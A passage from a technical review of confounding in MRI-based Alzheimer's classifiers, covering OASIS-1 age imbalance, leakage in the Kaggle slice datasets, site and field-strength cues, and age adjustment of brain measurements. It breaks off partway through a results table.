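There are 316 × 100 = 31,600 patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 26,897.5 / 31,600 = 0.85. The rule "60 or over means Alzheimer's" correctly classifies all 100 patients (100% sensitivity) and 218 of the 316 controls (69% specificity), for a balanced accuracy of 84.5%.

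Nearly all of this comes from the younger controls. Excluding them lowers each entry in the fourth column by 218 and reduces the number of correct pairs to 187.5 + 2,040 + 2,400 + 470 = 5,097.5. The remaining 98 controls and 100 patients form 9,800 pairs, so the AUC is 0.52. With a margin of error of about ±0.08, this is indistinguishable from chance.

A network could easily detect the age difference from the images. Marcus and colleagues measured brain volume as a share of the space inside the skull and found that age explained 75% of its variation among people without dementia. A network that learned only to estimate how much of the skull is filled with fluid would therefore be good at identifying young people.

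Marcus and colleagues included young people in the dataset because they wanted it to serve research on ageing as well as on Alzheimer's, and because the studies they drew on had recruited many young adults. *Multifractal Signatures of Ageing and Dementia Development* (2026) uses the dataset for both purposes, dividing the controls into young, middle-aged and elderly groups and comparing patients with elderly controls of about the same average age. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) sets the minimum age at 62, the age of the youngest patient, which leaves 93 controls.

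Sex and education also need checking after such a restriction. In the full dataset, 38% of controls and 41% of patients are men, so sex barely predicts the diagnosis. Among people aged 60 or over, only 27% of controls are men, and the AUC of sex alone rises from 0.52 to 0.57. These controls also average 14.5 years of education against about 13.5 for the patients, which gives education an AUC of about 0.59. Both variables predict the label better than age does in this older group, so a baseline that included only age would miss them.

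### Younger people without a CDR

Only participants aged 60 or over had the full clinical assessment. Before the scan, a technician asked younger adults about their medical history and use of psychoactive drugs. As a result, most of them have no CDR in the dataset's spreadsheet. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* counts 235 people with a rating, 135 of them controls. Of those controls, 98 are 60 or over, so the other 37 must be younger, with an average age of about 51.

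Many researchers nevertheless treat the missing ratings as 0. *Differential Age-Related Changes in Structural Covariance Networks* gives a CDR of 0 for 80 people aged 18 to 23 and another 80 aged 30 to 58. *Development of a brain MRI-based hidden Markov model for dementia recognition* does the same for 150 people under 60. Only 37 people under 60 have real ratings, so most of these zeros must be missing ratings.

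Coding the blank ratings as 0 is almost certainly medically correct, because Alzheimer's is extremely rare in people in their twenties. Marcus and colleagues also list everyone under 60 as "without dementia". But this coding skews the age distribution by adding 181 controls, all under 60. With only the rated participants, age ranks (37 × 100 + 5,097.5) / (135 × 100) of the pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.65. Coding the blanks as 0 raises the AUC to 0.85. Dropping the participants without ratings is only a partial remedy, since the 37 younger controls with ratings remain.

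### Recent classifiers trained on OASIS-1

*Gender and Age‐Aware Fully Convolutional Neural Network for Alzheimer's Detection* (Aithal and Sinha, 2025) used all 416 people. Its network processes the scan, then adds the person's age and gender just before the final decision. In five-fold cross-validation it had an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 96%. It performed better than a network without the age and gender inputs, and Aithal and Sinha conclude from this that demographic information improves such models.

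Their abstract gives no result for age and gender without the scan. By the count above, age alone would reach an AUC of 0.85. The network's AUC is 0.03 higher, a difference of about one standard error. Its balanced accuracy is 67.5%, well below the 84.5% of the "60 or over" rule, though a lower threshold for the network would probably have narrowed the gap. An improvement from adding age is to be expected in this sample, whether or not age helps to diagnose anyone over 60.

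*3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, published in March 2026, used only the 235 people with a CDR and split the data by subject. Its network takes the T1-weighted scan and a map each of grey matter, white matter and fluid. The network had an average accuracy of 72.3% and an AUC of 0.778. The paper compares these results with those of earlier image classifiers, but not with age alone, which would have had an AUC of 0.65.

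The two figures also allow an estimate of how well the network does among older people. An overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = share of pairs with a younger control × AUC in those pairs + share with an older control × AUC in those pairs

The 37 younger controls account for 3,700 of the 13,500 pairs. Even if the network ranked all of those correctly, it would need an AUC of about 0.69 on the other 9,800 pairs to reach 0.778 overall. Age alone has an AUC of only 0.52 on those 9,800 pairs, so the network seems to pick up information in older people's scans beyond their age, although part of it could be sex. The same calculation for Aithal and Sinha gives a minimum AUC of about 0.61, but younger controls make up 69% of their pairs, which more than triples the uncertainty. Their result is therefore compatible with chance performance among older people.

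Young controls can also flatter a test on outside data. In *A reproducible 3D convolutional neural network with dual attention module (3D-DAM)* (2023), researchers trained a network on ADNI and tested it on OASIS-1, where it had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 82.6%. The test included all 316 controls, so the network cleared about 261 of them. If it was right about all 218 people under 60, it cleared only 43 of the 98 older controls, or 44%. The true figure could be higher, but the published specificity cannot settle it. (The paper gives the controls' average age as 65. The counts and averages in Marcus and colleagues' table put it at 45.)

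A network may not use age even when age strongly predicts the label. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* used 100 patients and 100 controls drawn at random from OASIS-1. If the controls were drawn from all 316 available, about 69 of the 100 would be under 60, and the "60 or over" rule would classify about 84% of the sample correctly. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification* reports that networks working on single slices reached only 66% accuracy when all of a person's slices were on the same side of the split. These networks apparently did not learn to use age, although it could have improved their accuracy considerably.

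### The Kaggle slice sets

Many recent papers use two-dimensional slices from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, instead of the original scans and spreadsheet. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification* used the identifiers in the slice captions to trace one popular set of 86,437 slices to 366 people in OASIS-1. The "non-demented" class has 285 people, so at least 150 have no CDR. OASIS-1 has only 98 controls aged 60 or over, so at least 187 of the 285 are under 60. Age alone would predict the label with an AUC of about 0.83 or more.

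The class sizes in the Kaggle set suggest that it contains 61 slices from each of 1,417 scans. *XDementNET* (2025) describes taking slices 100 to 160, 61 in all, from each OASIS-1 scan, and the four classes have 67,222, 13,725, 5,002 and 488 images, all exact multiples of 61. The total is nearly four scans per person, and OASIS-1 contains three or four repeat scans of each person from the same session. The set therefore appears to hold several near-copies of almost every slice, and a random split will put near-copies in both the training and the test data.

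Splitting the data by slice makes very high scores easy to reach. *3D MRI-Based* reports 99.19% accuracy with a split by slice, but only 79.25%, or 42 of 53 people, with a split by person. If the test group had the same proportion of non-demented people as the whole dataset, labeling everyone "non-demented" would have been right for about 41.

*Colormap-Enhanced Vision Transformers for MRI-Based Multiclass (4-Class) Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Ahmed, 2025) reports 99.79% accuracy and an AUC of 100% on OASIS-1. The classifier colours each slice and passes it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Ahmed describes the dataset as 316 controls and 100 patients but trained on 15,490 images, including 5,002 of mild and 488 of moderate dementia, the same counts as in the Kaggle set. All 488 images of moderate dementia would then come from two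 people, and because Ahmed split the data randomly by image, slices from both people are most likely in both the training and the test data. Ahmed also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, and compared the result only with other image classifiers. *Hybrid Topological and Deep Feature Fusion* (2026) reports 99.93% accuracy on the same four classes.

Akpinar and Oduncuoglu (2026), in *Quantum Model Parallelism for MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Stages*, classified dementia severity using only the patients from this set, so the young controls did not affect the results. But they put 327 of the moderate dementia images in the training set and 161 in the test set. These images come from two people, with 244 slices each, so at least one person must have slices in both sets. An age baseline would not reveal this kind of overlap.

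The origin of the other popular set, which has 6,400 slices, is less certain. *Alzheimer MRI Preprocessed Dataset* offers a copy and says that the images come from "several websites, hospitals, and public repositories". Li (2026), in *Augmented Alzheimer MRI 4-Classes Dataset*, attributes the same four Kaggle classes to ADNI. But the set probably comes from OASIS-1, given its class counts and image size. It has 3,200 non-demented, 2,240 very mild, 896 mild and 64 moderate images. At 32 slices per person, the figure in XDementNET's description, the classes contain 100, 70, 28 and 2 people. OASIS-1 has exactly 70, 28 and 2 patients at CDR 0.5, 1 and 2. *A Cross-Paradigm CNN–Swin Transformer Ensemble with Super-Resolution Enhancement* gives the image size as 176 by 208 pixels, the same as a horizontal slice of OASIS-1's processed scans.

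The Kaggle set's images may come from an earlier study. In *Towards Alzheimer's Disease Classification through Transfer Learning* (2017), Hon and Khan picked 100 patients and 100 controls at random from OASIS-1 and kept the 32 most informative slices of each, 6,400 in all. *Binary Classification of Alzheimer Disease using sMRI Imaging modality and Deep Learning* (2018) reused those images, 5,120 for training and 1,280 for validation. A four-class set posted by Sufian (2025), in *Advancing Alzheimer’s Disease Detection in Clinical Settings*, has almost the same split, 5,121 and 1,279. No document confirms the connection, but if it is right, about 69 of the 100 controls in the Kaggle set are under 60.

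Akpinar and Oduncuoglu tested their method on a second Kaggle set, described as ADNI, with classes of 6,464, 9,600, 8,960 and 8,960 images. These sizes are 101 × 64, 3 × 3,200, 4 × 2,240 and 10 × 896, as they would be if someone had added altered copies to each class of the 6,400 slices. *Intelligent Alzheimer's diagnosis and disability assessment* used the "Augmented Alzheimer MRI Dataset", which has the same total of 33,984 images. The external test may therefore consist of OASIS-1 participants again.

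Nobody can run an age audit on these copies, because they lack ages, sexes and personal identifiers. Without identifiers, both *Intelligent Alzheimer's diagnosis* and the *Cross-Paradigm* paper split their data by image. The problem extends beyond Kaggle. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or patches, and that few of those that used convolutional networks reported splitting by person. The original OASIS-1 scans are free and include ages, so researchers who want this cohort have little reason to start from the copies.

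### ADNI and AIBL have close averages but unequal spreads

The age gap is much smaller in ADNI and AIBL than in OASIS-1. The figures for both cohorts come from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, and their AUCs are calculated assuming bell-shaped age distributions.

| Sample | Controls' age | Patients' age | d | AUC of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-1, everyone | 45 ± 24 | 77 ± 7 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
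| OASIS-1, 60 and over | 75.9 ± 9.0 | 76.7 ± 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| ADNI | 74.4 ± 5.8 | 75.0 ± 7.8 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| AIBL | 72.5 ± 6.2 | 73.9 ± 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) plots ADNI's ages by diagnosis and calls the distributions "broadly comparable". On the averages, that is fair. But patients' ages are more spread out than controls' in both cohorts, so patients are overrepresented among the youngest and the oldest participants. The ratio between the two bell curves shows how much an age favours one diagnosis over the other:

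log ratio = log(s_c / s_p) + (age − m_c)² / 2s_c² − (age − m_p)² / 2s_p²

Here m_c and m_p are the average ages of controls and patients. In ADNI, this makes an age of 60 about 2.6 times as common among patients as among controls, and an age of 88 about 2.9 times as common. At 75, the ratio is 0.75, so that age is slightly more common among controls.

The AUC of age misses this pattern because it only measures whether older people are more likely to be patients, and the excess of patients at the young end cancels the excess at the old end. Ranking people by how far they are from the average age, in either direction, would give an AUC of about 0.59 in ADNI and 0.58 in AIBL. A neural network can learn a rule like this, and so can a logistic regression if age squared is one of its inputs. Researchers should therefore include age squared in the non-imaging baseline and show the age histograms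 beside the averages.

Even an age-only AUC of 0.59 is far too low to explain a classifier AUC above 0.9. In a cohort like ADNI, a low baseline rules out a classifier succeeding only by estimating age. Its errors may still vary with age, as they can in any matched sample.

The result also applies only to the people in the audit. If researchers added OASIS-1's 218 younger controls to ADNI's 330 to get more training data, the AUC of age would rise from 0.52 to about 0.71. Researchers therefore need to repeat the audit on the final training and test sets, after all pooling and exclusions.

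## Check whether site, scanner and recruitment predict the label

Patients and controls can differ in site and scanner as well as age. Hospitals recruit different mixes of people, studies replace their scanners over the years, and researchers who pool datasets may take most of their patients from one source and most of their controls from another. Site and scanner affect how a scan looks, whatever the state of the brain. If they also correlate with diagnosis, a classifier can use them as a shortcut, even when patients and controls are matched for age.

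Suppose one hospital supplies 300 patients and 100 controls, and another supplies 100 patients and 300 controls. Labelling everyone from the first hospital as a patient and everyone from the second as a control is correct for 600 of the 800 people, or 75%. A network that can tell the two hospitals' scans apart can reach this accuracy without using any sign of disease.

### Field strength in ADNI

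The strength of an MRI scanner's magnet is measured in tesla (T), and stronger magnets give clearer images. ADNI's first phase mostly used 1.5 T scanners, and its later phases used 3 T. *A Quantitatively Interpretable Model for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Using Deep Counterfactuals* (2023) reports 822 people with first scans at 1.5 T and 718 at 3 T. Recruitment changed at about the same time. ADNI-GO, which began in 2010, focused on people at the very beginning of memory loss, according to *Leveraging both Lesion Features and Procedural Bias in Neuroimaging* (2020). Someone with mild cognitive impairment and a 3 T scan is therefore more likely to have joined with mild symptoms, and people with mild symptoms are less likely to develop dementia within a few years.

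A classifier could therefore use field strength as a cue in the common task of predicting whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within three years or stay stable. Suppose that half of 300 people scanned at 1.5 T progress, but only a quarter of 300 people scanned at 3 T do. The rule "1.5 T means progression" identifies 150 of the 225 people who progress and correctly labels 225 of the 375 others as stable, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* (Thibeau-Sutre et al., 2022) demonstrated this kind of bias in ADNI, where ignoring field strength distorted the measured performance of deep networks that predicted progression from MRI.

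Real classifiers don't do much better than the made-up rule at predicting progression. Samper-González and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*, calculated the balanced accuracy of a support vector machine separately for each field strength. For progression it was 60–62% at 1.5 T and 66–71% at 3 T, depending on whether the inputs were voxels or regional measurements. For Alzheimer's patients against controls it was 84–85% and 85–88%. They attribute the advantage of 3 T to the clearer images. Calculating accuracy separately also guards against confounding by field strength, because field strength can't help distinguish people within a subgroup who all have the same one.

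A cue that predicts the label in one task may be of little use in another. The sample in *Leveraging both Lesion Features and Procedural Bias in Neuroimaging* has 64 patients and 90 controls scanned at 1.5 T, and 66 patients and 110 controls scanned at 3 T, so the rule "1.5 T means Alzheimer's" has a balanced accuracy of only 52%.

*Impact of image acquisition systems on Alzheimer's disease-related atrophy detection* found that correcting ADNI's brain measurements for scanner differences reduced classification errors little or not at all. This suggests that the disease changes these measurements more than the scanner does, at least when every site follows a standard protocol. The corrections helped slightly in comparisons involving MCI, which fits the finding on progression, since a scanner cue matters most where the signs of disease are faint. A network that receives the whole image can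 also use brightness and noise, which a table of volumes largely leaves out.

### Identifying the site from the scan

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested how much a scan reveals about its origin. They collected 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 41 sites, 46% of them from people with Parkinson's disease and the rest from healthy participants. They trained a network to name the site, using 80% of each site's scans for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this with three versions of the images:

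| Version of the scan | What it keeps | Sites identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Brightness and anatomy | 85% |
| Intensity-harmonised | Anatomy, with brightness values matched to a reference brain | 85% |
| Deformation map | Only how far software had to stretch or shrink each part of the brain to fit a template | 54% |

Random guessing among 41 sites would be right about 2% of the time. As a check, Souza and colleagues shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites, and the networks identified the site correctly for about 10% of scans, the rate expected by chance. Matching the brightness values, a common correction, left the real site as recognisable as before.

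Some of the remaining information probably comes from the participants rather than the scanners. Disease status and scanner type both contributed significantly to the networks' accuracy, as did age for the deformation maps. With those maps, the network identified the correct site for 74% of healthy participants but only 32% of people with Parkinson's, and it relied on the ventricles and sulci, the fluid-filled spaces that widen with age. Errors in fitting the brain to the template could also differ between sites. The problem extends to data that Alzheimer's researchers use, because OASIS was one of the 41 sites and the networks recognised its scans very accurately in all three versions. The experiment shows that a network can identify the site from the image, but it doesn't show that a disease classifier would use that information.

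Researchers can repeat the same test after a correction. In *High-dimensional detection of imaging response to treatment in multiple sclerosis*, a support vector machine predicted a scanner's field strength from brain measurements with an AUC of 0.80 and its manufacturer with an AUC of 0.77. After the researchers statistically removed the effects of these variables from the measurements, both AUCs fell to 0.50, which is chance level. This type of classifier could no longer predict either variable, but a more flexible one might still have done so.

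### Contrast agent and image quality in Paris hospitals

Research cohorts use fixed protocols, but in ordinary hospitals the doctor chooses the type of scan to suit the suspected illness, so the choice can help predict the diagnosis. Bottani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia*, studied scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area and used each patient's diagnostic codes as labels. They examined confounding by image quality and by the use of a contrast agent, an injected substance that makes some tissues look brighter. Doctors often order contrast when they suspect a tumour or inflammation, so its presence may reflect why the patient was scanned.

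Balanced accuracy was over 17 percentage points too high when the training data were unbalanced in these respects. Bottani and colleagues describe performance after removing the imbalance as "very poor". With or without the imbalance, performance was well below that on ADNI. An age audit would not have revealed this problem, because a table of participants' ages includes neither variable.

### MUCRAN at Mass General Brigham

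In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) tried to remove eleven confounders at once: age, sex, ethnic group, religion, marital status, employment, whether the person was an inpatient or outpatient, and four technical settings, including imaging frequency, which is proportional to field strength. They trained a network called MUCRAN on 17,076 scans that Massachusetts General Hospital had collected before 2019, and tested it on the hospital's later scans and on scans from Brigham and Women's Hospital and elsewhere.

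MUCRAN's encoder condenses each scan into 1,024 numbers, and a second part of the network predicts the diagnosis and all eleven confounders from them. The encoder is trained to keep the diagnosis predictable while making the confounders look the same for everyone. An ordinary network could predict age, sex and the imaging frequency well. With MUCRAN, the AUC for every confounder was within about 0.1 of chance.

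Leming and colleagues trained ten copies of each model and averaged their outputs. They reported accuracy on all scans and on only the scans where the copies strongly agreed. The table shows results pooled across all the test hospitals. The age-matched sample contains equal numbers of people with and without an Alzheimer's label, all aged 55 or over, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test scans | MUCRAN | Ordinary network |
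|---|---|---|
| All ages, every scan | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| All ages, copies agree | 90.2% (5,564 scans) | 85.8% (8,979 scans) |
| Age-matched, every scan | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Age-matched, copies agree | 79.2% (706 scans) | 68.4% (1,238 scans) |

When both models had to classify every scan in the age-matched sample, removing the confounders made no difference to accuracy. MUCRAN, the model that removes them, did better only when each model was scored on the scans where its own copies agreed. MUCRAN's copies agreed on 18% of the age-matched scans, and the ordinary network's on 31%. A model that classifies fewer scans can leave out more of the hard ones, so a fair comparison would have both models classify the same number. Leming and colleagues don't report one.

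The abstract's comparison of 84.6% with 72.5% has the same weakness, since the two figures come from only 117 and 160 of the about 276 later age-matched scans at Massachusetts General. On all of those scans, the figures are 64.9% and 63.3%. The hospital's press release, reprinted by Neuroscience News as *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease*, gives the accuracy as 90.2% without mentioning that this covers only 29.4% of the test scans.

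Poor labels probably explain part of the low accuracy. Leming and colleagues counted a person as having Alzheimer's if the records showed a diagnosis code or a prescription for one of four dementia drugs, some of which doctors also prescribe for other dementias. (The paper prints the code as G35, which is multiple sclerosis. Alzheimer's is G30, so this may be a misprint.) They also trained the same kind of network to identify sex, which hospitals record reliably, and it was right for 85.7% of all scans. The images were therefore good enough for some tasks, but we can't tell from this result how much of the low accuracy came from bad labels and how much from the difficulty of seeing Alzheimer's in a routine scan. The group's later *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* extends the method to as many as 14 images per person, including CT and PET,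 and adds slice thickness and scanning sequence to the confounders.

### Repeated scans of one person

Participant identity is the most specific cue in a cohort. A network can learn to recognise individuals because skull shape and cortical folds change little between visits. If a participant's diagnosis also stays the same, recognising them is enough to predict the label correctly.

A random split by scan makes this almost unavoidable. In the ADNI sample of *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, by Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2020), 330 controls contributed 1,830 sessions and 336 patients contributed 1,106. Only people whose diagnosis stayed the same were in these two groups. If 80% of scans go into training at random, the chance that a test scan has at least one other scan of the same person in the training data is:

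1 − 0.2^(k − 1)

Here k is the number of scans the person had. For three scans the chance is 96%, and for five it is 99.8%. Splitting by subject reduces the chance to zero.

Wen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that trained convolutional networks to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. They found clear data leakage in six and possible leakage in another ten, which were described too vaguely to be sure. Hon and Khan's study, the probable origin of the 6,400 Kaggle slices, was one of the unclear cases. Some researchers split their data by slice or by visit. Others made altered copies of the images before splitting, chose their settings on the test data, or started from a network already trained on people who reappeared in the test set. Two teams reran the published code of one of the 16 studies and got 82% accuracy instead of the original 99%.

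Wen and colleagues then introduced the leak deliberately. They trained the same slice-based network on ADNI twice, splitting the data once by person and once by slice, and compared the network with classifiers that used three-dimensional data. The table shows balanced accuracies for distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from controls. All the models in it were trained on data from each person's first visit.

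| Classifier | Validation | ADNI test | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, split by slice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Slices, split by person | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Whole brain, 3D network | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Region around the hippocampus, 3D network | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Grey matter, support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

In this experiment, the leak from splitting by slice raised the validation score to 1.00, but the network did about as well on new people as the one trained on a proper split. The validation score was useless for estimating how the classifier would perform on new people.

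### Practice in 2026

Some researchers now routinely split by person, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, but papers that split by slice still appear. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, used the Kaggle set of 6,400 slices and reached 95.94% accuracy. The earlier four-stage studies they list all split by slice and described no protection against leakage.

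Deenadayalan and colleagues are more open about the problem in their own paper. Because the Kaggle images have no personal identifiers, they measured how closely each of their 960 test slices resembled the training slices. They found no exact duplicates, but 91.0% of the test slices had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with a training slice, where 1 means identical up to overall brightness. They therefore call their accuracy an upper bound. Downsized slices of two different brains can also look very similar, so the 91.0% doesn't show how many participants the training and test sets share. They give no comparison with slices known to come from different people.

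Deenadayalan and colleagues also tested the network on OASIS, which they describe as an independent source. If the 6,400 slices come from OASIS-1, as the class counts suggest, some people may be in both datasets. Researchers need to know where both datasets came from to establish that a test is external.

### Predict the label from site and scanner alone

Researchers can check the scan's origin the same way they check age. They can count the patients and controls at each site, on each scanner model, at each field strength and in each year of recruitment, then train a logistic regression to predict diagnosis from these variables. They test it on people it hasn't seen, because otherwise a site with two patients and no controls would look perfectly predictive. If a site has only patients or only controls, no correction can separate the effect of the site from the effect of the disease there.

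*Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* reports a related check on data from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center. It uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I = Σ p(site, label) · log [p(site, label) / (p(site) · p(label))]

The sum is over every combination of site and label, and zero means that the two are unrelated. The mutual information with diagnosis was 0.010 for the scanner's manufacturer and 0.065 for the research centre, and the paper calls both negligible. But with two equally common labels and natural logarithms, 0.010 corresponds to a rule that is right 57% of the time, and 0.065 to one that is right 68% of the time. The conversion is only rough here, because there were four diagnoses and many centres, and small centres push the mutual information estimate up. An AUC from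 a logistic regression would be easier to judge.

The same paper plots the scans in two dimensions, and the plot shows no visible clusters by centre or manufacturer. This is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to predict the site, because reducing a scan to two dimensions can hide differences that a trained network would detect.

### Hold out whole sites

A subject-level split still leaves people from every site in both the training and test data, so a classifier can score higher by learning which sites recruited more patients. To prevent this, researchers can train on all sites but one, test on the one left out and repeat for each site. If accuracy is clearly lower than with a subject-level split and training sets of the same size, the classifier probably relied on features of particular sites, unless the left-out sites had harder cases.

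Researchers should compute the AUC separately for each site. If they pool the scores first, many of the patient-control pairs include people from different sites, and scanner differences can raise or lower the AUC. A patient and a control from the same site usually share a scanner and a recruitment policy, so these can't help the classifier rank one above the other.

Holding out sites doesn't remove a cue that exists at all of them. For example, ADNI moved from 1.5 T to 3 T when a new phase of the whole study began. A network that had learned to associate 1.5 T with progression could use the same association at a held-out ADNI site, so researchers should also report results within each field strength.

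Leming and colleagues ran a larger version of this check at Brigham and Women's, after training only on scans from Massachusetts General. On all age-matched scans made since 2019, MUCRAN's accuracy was 64.9% at Massachusetts General and 55.3% at Brigham and Women's. The second figure comes from 293 scans and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is compatible with chance. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.5%.

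### Test on a cohort with different recruitment

All of Wen and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on ADNI, kept most of their accuracy on AIBL but lost much of it on OASIS. AIBL's entry criteria and scanning settings are similar to ADNI's, while those of OASIS are not. The accuracy on AIBL can't come from cues that exist only in ADNI, such as the identity of its participants, but it could come from a cue that both cohorts share.

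A classifier could learn to use the wider spread of ages among patients, which is found in both ADNI and AIBL. In the OASIS sample, ages vary more among controls (standard deviation 8.4 years, compared with 7.0 for patients), so a classifier that had learned this pattern would do worse there. The effect is too small to explain the drop in performance on OASIS, but testing on AIBL alone would not have revealed it. Research cohorts with the same entry criteria also tend to exclude the same people, including many with depression or other brain diseases whom memory clinics routinely see.

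A drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. OASIS labels are based on the CDR alone, and people who would be classed as having MCI in ADNI are classed as patients in OASIS. Only 28% of OASIS patients had a CDR of 1 or more, compared with 52% in ADNI and 59% in AIBL, so the OASIS patients were harder to detect. For these reasons, Wen and colleagues had not expected their models to generalize to OASIS. The greater severity of AIBL patients may have hidden some loss of accuracy in that cohort.

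Predicting progression was less successful, even on AIBL. A whole-brain network trained on repeated visits had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on the ADNI test set and 0.50, or chance, on AIBL. The AIBL group had only 13 stable and 20 progressing people, but the drop is larger than the resulting margin of error of about 0.17. A network that had learned ADNI's link between field strength and progression could fail this way, because AIBL's scanners have no connection with ADNI's phases. Other differences could also be responsible, such as AIBL's stable group being four years older on average than ADNI's.

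Testing on several cohorts makes it easier to separate these explanations. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* used 3,117 scans from research cohorts and memory clinics, with a neuroradiologist's visual ratings as the labels. This avoids differences in how cohorts define diagnoses, although the ratings describe how the brain looks and not what disease the person has. For a diagnostic classifier, the most useful external cohort is one where patients and controls came through the same clinic and had the same kind of scan, because the reason for referral and the choice of scanner are then weak predictors of the diagnosis.

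## Compare errors across ages and adjust the measurements for age

A classifier's errors can depend on age even in a cohort where neither age nor site predicts the diagnosis, because an old control's scan can look like a young patient's. Overall accuracy and the groups' average ages don't reveal this pattern, so researchers need to look at which people the classifier got wrong.

### The ages of missed patients and falsely flagged controls

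The simplest test is to compare the average age of the patients the classifier missed with that of the controls it flagged as patients. If the classifier treats signs of ageing as signs of disease, the flagged controls will be older. Researchers should also compare each group of errors with the correctly classified people who have the same diagnosis, because in a cohort whose controls are older than its patients, the two groups of errors would differ in age even if the classifier ignored age.

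Dukart and colleagues ran this test on their 80 patients and 79 controls, matched for average age, sex and education. They trained the support vector machine on half of the people, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. It misclassified 27 of the 159 people, and the patients it classified as controls were significantly younger than the controls it classified as patients (p = 0.02, one-tailed). Matching the average ages did not prevent this, partly because the patients' ages varied more (a standard deviation of 7.0 years, against 4.9 for controls), so the sample still included young patients.

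Falahati and colleagues found the same pattern in 297 patients and 340 controls, whose mean ages were 75.7 and 75.0. They measured the thickness of 34 areas of cortex and the volume of 21 other structures, and combined these measurements in a linear classifier. The 31 controls misclassified as patients had a mean age of 79.1, compared with 74.5 for the other controls. The 54 patients misclassified as controls had a mean age of 73.3, compared with 76.2 for the other patients.

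### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC by age band

Average ages show that a problem exists but not how much it affects people of a given age. To measure this effect, researchers can divide the test set into age bands, such as under 70, 70 to 79, and 80 or over, and calculate AUC, sensitivity and specificity in each band, using the same threshold for sensitivity and specificity in every band.

Falahati and colleagues' averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of what a breakdown by age would have shown. If ages in each group were normally distributed, specificity was about 97% at age 70 but only 75% at 85, so a quarter of healthy 85-year-olds would have received a false positive. Sensitivity rose from about 79% at 70 to 87% at 85. The overall specificity of 90.9% and sensitivity of 81.8% do not show either trend.

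The AUC within an age band compares patients only with controls of similar age. If ageing raises everyone's score by the same amount, a fixed threshold gives higher sensitivity and lower specificity at older ages, but the AUC is the same in every band. A threshold that changes with age would correct this. If the AUC is lower in the oldest band, the disease is harder to distinguish there, and changing the threshold will not make it easier.

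Every figure needs a confidence interval because each age band contains few people. If a band has 25 patients and the classifier finds 20 of them, sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 91%. An AUC of 0.85 from 25 patients and 25 controls has a margin of error of about 0.11. As in comparisons between cohorts, patients should also be similarly impaired across bands.

### How age adjustment works

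Dukart and colleagues proposed removing the effect of normal ageing from the measurements before training the classifier. The first step is to fit a straight line to each measurement, using controls only:

measurement = a + b × age

Here a is a constant and b is the average change per year. Least squares gives the slope:

b = Σ (age − average age) × (measurement − average measurement) / Σ (age − average age)²

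The second step is to subtract the age term from everyone's measurement, patients' included. Subtracting b × age gives the value expected at age zero, so it is easier to read the result if a typical age, such as 75, serves as the reference:

adjusted measurement = measurement − b × (age − 75)

Changing the reference age shifts each measurement by the same amount for everyone and does not affect the classification. Dukart and colleagues fitted a separate line for every grey-matter voxel, and Falahati and colleagues fitted one for each of their 55 measures.

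As an invented example, suppose that 75-year-old controls have an average hippocampal volume of 7.0 cm³, counting both sides, and that the volume falls by 0.05 cm³ per year, so b = −0.05. Patients of the same age average 5.6 cm³, and the classifier labels anyone below the midpoint of 6.3 cm³ as a patient.

| Person | Measured volume | Unadjusted result | Adjusted volume | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
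| Control aged 88 | 6.2 cm³ | Falsely flagged | 6.2 + 0.05 × 13 = 6.85 cm³ | Correct |
| Patient aged 62 | 6.4 cm³ | Missed | 6.4 − 0.05 × 13 = 5.75 cm³ | Correct |

The control's hippocampus is smaller than the patient's, so no single threshold on the measured volumes could classify both people correctly. After adjustment for age, the control's hippocampal volume is 1.1 cm³ larger than the patient's.

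### What the adjustment changed

In Dukart and colleagues' sample, adjustment raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.0%, and the ages of missed patients and flagged controls no longer differed significantly. Falahati and colleagues compared adjustment with a simpler method, in which they gave the classifier age as an additional input:

| Model | Errors (of 637) | Accuracy | Age of flagged controls | Age of missed patients | MMSE of missed patients |
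|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 85 | 86.7% | 79.1 | 73.3 | 24.2 |
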